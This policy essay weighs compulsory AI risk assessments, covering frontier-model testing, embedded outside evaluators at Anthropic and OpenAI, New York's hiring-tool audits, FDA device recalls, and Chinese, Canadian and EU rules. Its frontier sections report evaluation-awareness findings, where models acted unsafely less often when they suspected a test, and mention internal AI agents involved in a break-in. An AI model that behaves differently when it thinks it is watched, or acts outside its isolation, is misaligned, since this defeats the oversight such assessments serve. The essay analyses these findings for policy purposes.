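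An outside reviewer can check material that a developer leaves out of its published risk assessment. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit METR read an unredacted version of the report and judged both its evidence and its reasoning. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but these are a weaker check on releases because a developer could release a model months before the auditor arrived.

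Requiring permission is the only one of these rules that takes the decision to release away from the firm. China comes close to this for some AI apps, which must have a security assessment and a government registration before an app store lists them. Suppose a regulator's review delays a frontier model by a month, costs the developer and its customers $50 million, and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a disaster. The review is worthwhile only if the disaster would have cost more than $50 billion. A pandemic could easily cost that much, but no CV-screening tool could do that much damage, so the case for requiring permission applies only to a handful of models.

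### Harm that nobody can undo

The case for requiring risk assessment before release is strongest when the harm would be irreparable. A developer cannot recall weights it has published, and compensation does little for the victims of an epidemic. By contrast, an employer can reconsider a job applicant who was unfairly rejected, at least if someone notices in time.

Competition gives firms a reason to skip tests. Suppose two rivals each need a month to test a new model, and a month's lead gains the leader $20 million and costs the other firm the same amount. Each firm is then $20 million better off skipping the tests, whatever the other does. Both skip them, neither gains a lead, and the public gets two untested models. If the law requires both firms to test, neither falls behind the other. This argument for mandatory testing is weaker where a serious rival is outside the law's reach, or where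 customers would pay more for a tested model.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive wants the federal government to impose his proposed rules on all frontier companies. A firm caught in this kind of race would ask for that, but so would a firm that had already paid for its safety work and wanted its rivals to pay for it too.

Early changes also take less work. If the software firm discovers before launch that the order of two CVs affects the result, it only has to change its code. Once 500 employers have each used the tool on 400 applicants, somebody also has to decide what to do about those 200,000 people.

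### Unforeseen uses, paperwork and delay

Critics are right that nobody can foresee what people will do with a general-purpose model, but an assessment can cover the model's abilities without predicting each use. The firm that thinks of a new use can then assess it, as the Human Technology Institute proposed for Australia. Neither assessment would catch faults that appear only when several firms' components work together, which is a serious gap for AI agents.

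A more damaging criticism is that firms will learn to produce documents instead of safe products. In the simulations described earlier, most firms' strategies stayed at the edge of fixed rules even after the regulator adapted. The best remedy is to attach consequences to what the documents contain. Firms will answer yes if they are asked only whether they "considered" bias. If they have to name the result that would stop a release and the person who made the decision, a regulator can compare that decision with the evidence.

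Delay and cost affect small firms most. A $300,000 assessment is 15% of annual revenue for a firm that earns $2 million, and 0.03% for one that earns $1 billion. Exempting small firms would leave some dangerous products unassessed, so it would be better to scale the work to the risk and let toolmakers rely on their suppliers' tests. Delay can also affect whole countries. GovAI, a research organisation, notes that frontier AI companies have sometimes released models late in the EU and UK or not at all, though regulation may not always be the reason.

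Products also change after release. The software firm may replace the underlying model, or an employer may find a new use for the tool, and the assessment then no longer matches the product or how it is used. This objection supports a duty to reassess after important changes, as well as the main alternative to assessment, which is to monitor products in use and act quickly on any problems found.

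Monitoring is better at finding some faults. Ten employers who pooled their results could detect a bias in the CV tool that none of them could see alone, and that the firm's tests on invented CVs might have missed. By then, however, 4,000 real people would have applied through a biased tool. A firm can reduce this harm by starting with a few employers who agree to have recruiters read every CV, and selling the tool widely only once the results look sound.

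For rare disasters, evidence from use comes only after a disaster has happened. Developers also cannot monitor use when customers run downloaded copies. Assessment before release and monitoring afterwards therefore serve different purposes, and the argument for relying on monitoring alone holds only for products whose harms are frequent, visible and reparable.

### How far to trust tests of frontier models

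Whether the objection that tests are immature holds depends on what the tests are meant to measure. Developers usually choose test prompts to be difficult, severe or adversarial, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Such prompts are useful for finding how badly a model can behave under pressure, but they are poor at predicting how often it will misbehave with ordinary users. They miss many situations, do not resemble normal requests, and may allow the model to detect that it is being tested.

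Even a perfectly realistic test can miss rare failures. Suppose a model passes all of 1,000 test requests. Its true failure rate could still be 0.3%, since at that rate it would pass them all by luck about one time in 20. At ten million requests a day, that rate would produce 30,000 failures a day.

The same paper proposes a way to make tests more realistic. Researchers give the new model conversations taken from actual use and have it write new replies. They then check the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how common each will be after release. These estimates were generally better than those from traditional tests, and the method gave the model fewer clues that it was being tested. The method is promising but less settled for agents that make heavy use of other software. Developers would still need the adversarial tests, because a developer with no existing users would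 have few conversations to draw on and ordinary traffic is unlikely to contain many attempts to build a weapon.

Risk assessments could be misleading if models recognise that they are being tested. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks, some of which involved controlling a simulated robot. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the cases where its written reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the other cases. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when their reasoning showed suspicion. If a model with DeepSeek's rates suspected a test one time in five, the measured rate would be 36% instead of 39%, which is a tolerable error. If it always suspected a test, the measured rate would be 24%, and the assessment would miss more than a third of the unsafe behaviour.

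The comparison does not prove that suspicion made the models behave better, because the tasks that made them suspicious may have differed from the rest. Suspicion also had no consistent effect. In one case, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be right, then carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

Developers can partly check for this problem by comparing how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests and during real use, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does. For most of the tests the rates were similar, which suggests that the model did not find them unusually artificial. The exception was a set of attempts to bypass its safeguards, where noticing the attempt may be helpful. But this check detects only what a model writes down, and some models show their reasoning too rarely for outsiders to draw firm conclusions, as *SayDo*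 notes of the GPT models it tested.

A test that uncovers a dangerous ability is much stronger evidence than one that finds nothing. This is a reason for the law to require developers to act on bad results, and not to treat a pass as proof of safety or as a defence in court.

### Models that do harm before release

Both of OpenAI's incidents in 2026 happened before any release, so an assessment due just before release would have come too late. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, which found that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role.

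Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument against the usual practice of giving outsiders a nearly finished model shortly before launch. Apollo, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, adds that much of the risk depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use. Testing the model alone cannot measure that. Apollo sells its expertise to the companies it wants to examine more closely, but the incidents support its point about timing.

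A legislature could attach duties to events before release. The start of a large training run is easy to identify from the planned computing power, and Australia's 2024 proposal would have required some developers to report such runs. At that stage, however, there is no model to test, so the assessment could cover only plans and security. A duty that begins when the developer first lets a model act on outside networks would apply closer to the time when the model could cause harm, and would have suited the Medicare incident. It would not have been enough for the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was supposed to have isolated those agents. To cover such cases, the developer would also have to test the isolation.

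The other option is to assess the company at regular intervals, regardless of what it is releasing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* took this approach, assessing whether several companies' internal AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to run without human knowledge or permission. Regular assessments avoid arguments about which event counts as a release, but a model could go from first use to a serious incident between two assessments. The quarterly summaries of internal risks that Illinois will require have the same weakness.

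The EU AI Act may already apply to some unreleased models. In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Andrš concludes that companies cannot assume the Act excludes what they keep in-house. According to the paper, the Act covers firms that put an AI system into service, including for their own use, and firms outside the EU whose systems produce output used there. But the Act excludes systems and models made solely for scientific research and development, and most testing before a product reaches the market or enters service.

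Whether the Act covers a general-purpose model is harder to settle, because its duties on such models depend on their being placed on the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, exempts a developer's own model used for purely internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that uses an unreleased model to write most of the code for its public chatbot would struggle to call that use inessential. A model still in training looks much more like exempt development work. The Act is therefore a better basis for supervising established internal use than for preventing an accident in a training run.

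### What evaluators inside the companies can see

The developer is the obvious choice to assess risk because it has the model, the data and the staff, but it also has the strongest reason to find that the model is ready. In a report made public in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

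In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought they might have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difference from Anthropic's assessment is small, but only an outsider with access to private documents would notice it. A threshold set in advance is useful only if someone other than the developer can say when a model may have crossed it.

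Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to place such outsiders inside their companies. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Sizov (2026), a journalist, reports that six people have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can remove material in narrow categories such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say whether it thinks a removal was justified.

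OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announces arrangements that divide the work among four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the projects, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms of the others.

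| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, over four months with a team of six |
| METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and probably its monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, over six weeks |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

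These projects cover training and internal use, so they deal with the timing problem better than a test before launch could. Critics say OpenAI had promised more, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the projects are narrow and that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages.

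Apollo's team must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. It cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The rule on conversations is the more worrying restriction, because an evaluator is most likely to hear of an unknown problem from someone the company did not think to put forward.

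METR's earlier work at Anthropic shows how much even a willing company may withhold. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR spent 11 weeks there and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers how much was missing only because it had negotiated the right to do so.

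### Whether government should do the checking

The British parliamentary committee that wrote *Guardrails for growth* asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a reply on 4 December, Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

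Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The main difference is that a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, has close social ties to the industry and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote in September, before the terms were public, and goes too far in suggesting that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since METR has published findings less favorable to the company than the company's own. But Gyges is right about METR's lack of authority, because only a law can guarantee access to a company that would prefer to refuse it.

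A government assessor could read trade secrets under a duty of confidentiality and act on what it found, but it would have less expertise than the companies. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on putting California's SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a compromise. Companies know the most, so they design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, which government bodies have the power to verify. Legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait. The report argues that the law eases this dilemma because the disclosures provide evidence for better rules later.

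It is less clear how much verification will happen. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law lacks a robust requirement for outside checks and may catch only egregious violations. It quotes *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which first outlined the "trust but verify" approach to frontier AI. That report found transparency insufficient on its own because companies can distort what the public knows, as tobacco firms did. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* partly agrees, recommending that California strengthen its supply of evaluators and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It discloses that its contributors include a member of Transluce, which could gain from more demand for evaluators, and two people who have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

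Congress could settle the question of access nationally. Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that transparency laws were not enough, though they had seemed the most that was possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he now proposes five principles for legislation, including a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. Terry describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. Stanton, in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), expects the prospects for legislation to change when Democrats take control of both houses in January, though the White House may still resist.

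A law requiring outside risk assessment before release would soon face a shortage of evaluators. METR is already working with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the teams whose size is public have six members each. If Congress required an outside check of every frontier model before more evaluators were trained, developers would have to wait or receive a hurried review. Congress could begin with the few companies whose models are the most capable, and give a public body the right to see everything the evaluators see.

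## What compulsory assessments have achieved and cost

Outside checks of frontier models have barely begun, but several governments have required assessments of other AI systems for years. New York City's rule on hiring tools is the closest of these to the CV example.

### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and applies to employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion. Every year an independent auditor must compare how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

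The law places no duties on the firms that sell the tools. Yet most employers that use such tools rent them, and *Null Compliance* (2024) notes that these employers and their auditors typically lack direct access to the software's workings or training data. The city's rules also leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

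The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the CV tool shortlists 18 of 200 men and 12 of 200 women, the rates are 9% and 6%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.67. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, though an applicant could still sue under discrimination law.

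For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer.

| Employers | Number checked | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The others did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. An employer that rejects everyone the CV tool ranks below 30th needs an audit, but one that rents the same tool and says its recruiters give the score no more weight than work experience does not. Outsiders cannot check how an employer uses the tool, so a missing audit may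 mean that the employer broke the law, uses a tool the law does not cover, or uses no tool. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. However, auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. An employer has a reason to withhold a low ratio, because the maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year, while publishing the ratio could help applicants win more than that in a discrimination case.

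*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed a later and larger collection of 116 audits, from 44 reports that employers and suppliers had published by November 2024, and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This less favourable result does not contradict the earlier count, because each audit contains many ratios and a single one below 0.8 places it in the 53%.

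The audits were often poor evidence. In 83% of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants known to be Black, and the race of another 100 applicants is unknown. If all 100 were Black, the true selection rate for Black applicants could be from 20% to 70%. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 under extreme assumptions like this one, and 28% if the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest.

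About one report in six used test data instead of records of real applicants. Some auditors made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, so their results could not show anything about how the tool treats people.

An audit based on complete, real data can still miss a disparity at the employer's cut-off. For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If 200 men and 200 women apply and 100 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, which indicates parity. But if the employer considers only the top 30 applicants, and they are 20 men and 10 women, the women's ratio at that cut-off is 0.5.

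### Enforcement by hotline

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the first two years of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints to enforce the law, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

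The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including asking companies to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it now has a more aggressive commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions are one of its priorities. No penalty under Local Law 144 was apparent by early December 2026, so nobody yet knows how employers would respond to serious enforcement.

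### Medical devices and their recalls

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) places the main duty on the manufacturer and can keep a device off the market. It had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by July 2025, according to TechTarget. Most came through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one the FDA has already cleared. Healthcare Brew (2025) notes that this route does not normally require clinical data. A device can therefore pass a compulsory assessment even if nobody has tested it on patients.

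In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI-enabled devices with the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%). Those 60 devices had 182 recalls in total, 109 of them for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. A recall can mean correcting a device's software as well as withdrawing it from use.

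After adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance period, the researchers found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. If a validated device had a 4% chance of recall, a comparable device with no reported validation would have a chance of about 10%.

This does not prove that clinical testing prevents recalls. Manufacturers that run trials may be more careful in other ways, and people are more likely to notice a fault in a widely used device. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, which may partly reflect how many hospitals use their products. The researchers also relied on public summaries, which may leave out some tests, and had little time to follow devices cleared after 2022.

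Even so, this is better evidence than New York's of what an assessment should contain, because it links each product's testing to what happened afterwards. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring tests on new patients, or giving a device temporary clearance that lapses unless the manufacturer supplies more evidence. Temporary clearance would suit software that performs well in one hospital and badly in another. Healthcare Brew cites a review that found such declines were frequent, even among AI programs with strong clinical data before release.

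The FDA also lets manufacturers plan some changes in advance. A significant change to a device normally needs a new application, which is awkward for software that its maker keeps retraining. Under a 2022 law, the manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its original application. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will test them, and assess their risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

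For example, the maker of a tool that reads scans could plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner and to release the new version only if it missed no more tumours than the old one. Using the tool to look for a different disease would fall outside the plan. The EU AI Act similarly lets a provider use its conformity assessment to plan for later changes, and the software firm in the CV example could plan to replace its language model in this way.

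### China's filing system

China requires providers to file generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and to assess their security before offering them to the public. An app that only calls a model that has already been filed just needs to be registered with the local regulator, so the model's provider does the main assessment once and many downstream firms can rely on it. But a generative AI product may also need a separate filing for its algorithm (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026).

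The figures below come from Digital Policy Alert, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The last of these is the national regulator's latest notice of filed services.

| Running total at | Services filed nationally | Apps and functions registered locally |
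|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Filings rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. The requirement has not stopped companies from launching services, although it may delay them. In February, officials in Beijing announced that they had cut the average filing time there to two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026).

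Unlike New York, China sets pass marks. Under the technical standard first issued in 2024, a provider tests its model on at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second limit prevents a model from passing by refusing almost everything. But the standard counts politically forbidden content as a risk alongside discrimination and privacy violations, so a high score partly measures how well a model censors political content.

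The number of filings does not show how much harm the system prevents. In July 2026 the regulator reported that it had acted against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of an enforcement campaign, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin. That is over six times the number of services and apps on the registers by October. The total does not show whether most of those products had evaded filing, or whether many had been filed but had faults the assessments missed or had changed since.

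### Canada's questionnaire for government systems

Since April 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before using a new automated system to make or support administrative decisions about people. The department that will use the system answers a questionnaire about the system's purpose, data and likely effects, and publishes the result. The questionnaire score places the system at one of four levels. At the second level and above, the department must obtain a peer review, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision.

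This puts the duty on an organisation that controls the use and can refuse to buy an unsuitable product. The weakness is that the department also scores its own answers. It can reduce its risk score by 15% if its precautions earn at least 80% of the available points. A system that scored 55% would fall to about 47%, moving from the third level to the second, where it may make decisions without a person. The department's own description of its precautions could therefore remove one of the most important rules, that a person makes the decision, although sensible precautions can justify lighter rules.

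Few assessments have become public. In 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden of Western University in Ontario listed about 300 automated tools in use across the Canadian government, while the public register held fewer than 20 assessments. Some of those tools did not need one, because the rule does not cover older systems or tools that play no part in decisions about people.

### What stricter enforcement would leave unsolved

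New York would see more audits if it fined every employer that lacked a required one. If it also made employers declare whether they use a hiring tool and, if they think the law doesn't cover it, why, researchers could calculate a rate of non-compliance. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register, which would stop employers from quietly replacing or withdrawing unfavourable results. The Comptroller's findings support changes like these but provide little evidence on whether a good bias audit reduces discrimination.

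Enforcement would not give an employer access to its supplier's data. New York City chose to bind employers partly because it has power over them, whereas many suppliers are based elsewhere. A supplier's customers can still share an audit, because the city's law lets auditors pool results from several employers. Gerchick and colleagues found reports on tools from one supplier, HireVue, in which different employers appeared to publish the same analysis. However, an employer may rely on a pooled audit that includes no data on its own applicants. Moving the whole duty to the supplier would have the same drawback, so the employer would still have to report how its cut-off affects each group.

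Other faults lie in the assessment itself and would remain even with a perfect regulator and the duty on the right party. A ratio calculated at the median would still miss an unfair top 30, and an audit of random numbers would still be worthless. A legislature would have to specify better measures and better data to fix these faults, though missing data on race is harder to fix because applicants may decline to give it.

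The medical device record is the most useful for judging assessments themselves, because its failures are harder to blame on ignorance of the product or weak enforcement. The manufacturer knows its product, and the FDA has far more power than New York's hotline. Faulty devices still reached the market, more often when their makers had reported no clinical validation. This suggests that comparing a new product with an old one on paper is a poor substitute for testing it on the people it will affect.

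### What compliance with the EU AI Act might cost

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated the cost of compliance. For an average high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop, it expected the supplier to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. It expected the organisation using the system to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

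A study for the Commission, led by the Brussels research institute CEPS, gave higher figures than the Commission's own. A supplier that was not already doing any of the required work would spend €29,277 on each system, or 17% of its development cost. A firm with no quality management system would pay another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The Commission's figure was lower partly because it left out work that firms would do anyway.

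The dispute became heated when the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of AI regulation, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It also said that a small business with a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. CEPS researchers replied that the think tank had reached the first figure by wrongly applying the 17% to all AI spending, although the Commission expected only a minority of systems to be high-risk. They were right, but the figure for small businesses is harder to dismiss, because it is based largely on the cost of a quality management system, which a young software firm may well lack.

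The example below uses the CEPS study's figures. A small firm with €2 million in annual revenue sells one high-risk system, the CV tool. A large firm with €1 billion in revenue sells 20 such systems and also has to set up quality management, which costs it the top of the estimated range. Neither firm needs an outside assessor.

| | Small firm starting from nothing | Small firm with quality management in place | Large firm starting from nothing |
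|---|---|---|---|
| Work on each system | €29,277 | €29,277 | €29,277 |
| Quality management, per system | €193,000 | €0 | €16,500 |
| Set-up cost per system | €222,277 | €29,277 | €45,777 |
| Total set-up cost as a share of annual revenue | 11% | 1.5% | 0.09% |

The small firm starting from nothing pays nearly five times as much per system as the large one, and over 100 times as much relative to its revenue. Almost all of the difference per system arises because the large firm spreads the cost of quality management over 20 systems. Help with that requirement, such as a simpler version, would therefore benefit small firms more than cutting product tests. The cost per customer depends on sales. If 500 employers rent the CV tool, €222,277 comes to about €445 each, but a firm with five customers would have to recover over €44,000 from each.

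These figures are rough and date from before companies commonly built products on large language models and before the EU settled the final text of the Act. They also leave out what the employer pays to train recruiters and monitor the tool. A firm with an existing quality system would probably have to pay something to adapt it.

When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, it said that simpler rules for small and medium-sized companies, including shorter technical documentation, would save at least €225 million a year. The larger figure of up to €5 billion in savings by 2029 covered the Commission's whole package of digital reforms, including changes to data and cybersecurity rules, so it should not be credited to the AI amendment.

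The €225 million is hard to reconcile with the 2021 study, which put the cost of documentation and record-keeping at €4,390 per system. Even if firms saved all of that, more than 51,000 systems would have to benefit every year to reach €225 million. Documentation may cost more than CEPS expected, and the claim also covers other simplifications, but the Commission's two sets of estimates suggest very different burdens.

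Postponing the duties for hiring tools by 16 months also saves money. For the small firm starting from nothing, delaying €222,277 of spending is worth about €15,000 at 5% interest, and the firm avoids about €95,000 in maintenance. A firm that had already prepared for August 2026 saves much less. Neither calculation includes the harm to applicants if firms use the extra time to keep selling tools they have not tested properly.

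### Evidence that researchers still need

No study has established whether Local Law 144 reduced discrimination. Researchers could investigate this by comparing how the same tool treated applicants in New York and elsewhere before and after July 2023, provided that employers recruiting in both places kept the records and agreed to share them. They would also need to know when employers stopped using a tool because of the law. In *Null Compliance*, one company said it had chosen not to use its tools for New York jobs. That would have reduced discrimination only if its recruiters were fairer than the tools.

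Recall rates for medical devices should account for how many patients each device serves, or widely used devices will look more dangerous than rarely used ones. The FDA could also compare devices whose makers planned their changes in advance with similar devices whose makers applied for each change separately. If advance plans led to more recalls, the time saved might not be worth it.

China's regulator names the services that pass, but it would be more useful to know how many fail or change their models to pass. If nearly every applicant passed without changes, the two months spent on filing would be hard to justify on safety grounds. Canada could similarly check whether its assessments lead to changes by keeping the first draft of each one and comparing it with the system the department eventually used.

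The EU can begin collecting data on actual costs before its duties for hiring tools start in December 2027. A regulator could ask a sample of suppliers to record the hours they spend on each requirement and say which work they would have done without the law. The sample should include firms that abandon a product because of the cost, since a survey of firms still selling would miss those that found compliance most expensive.
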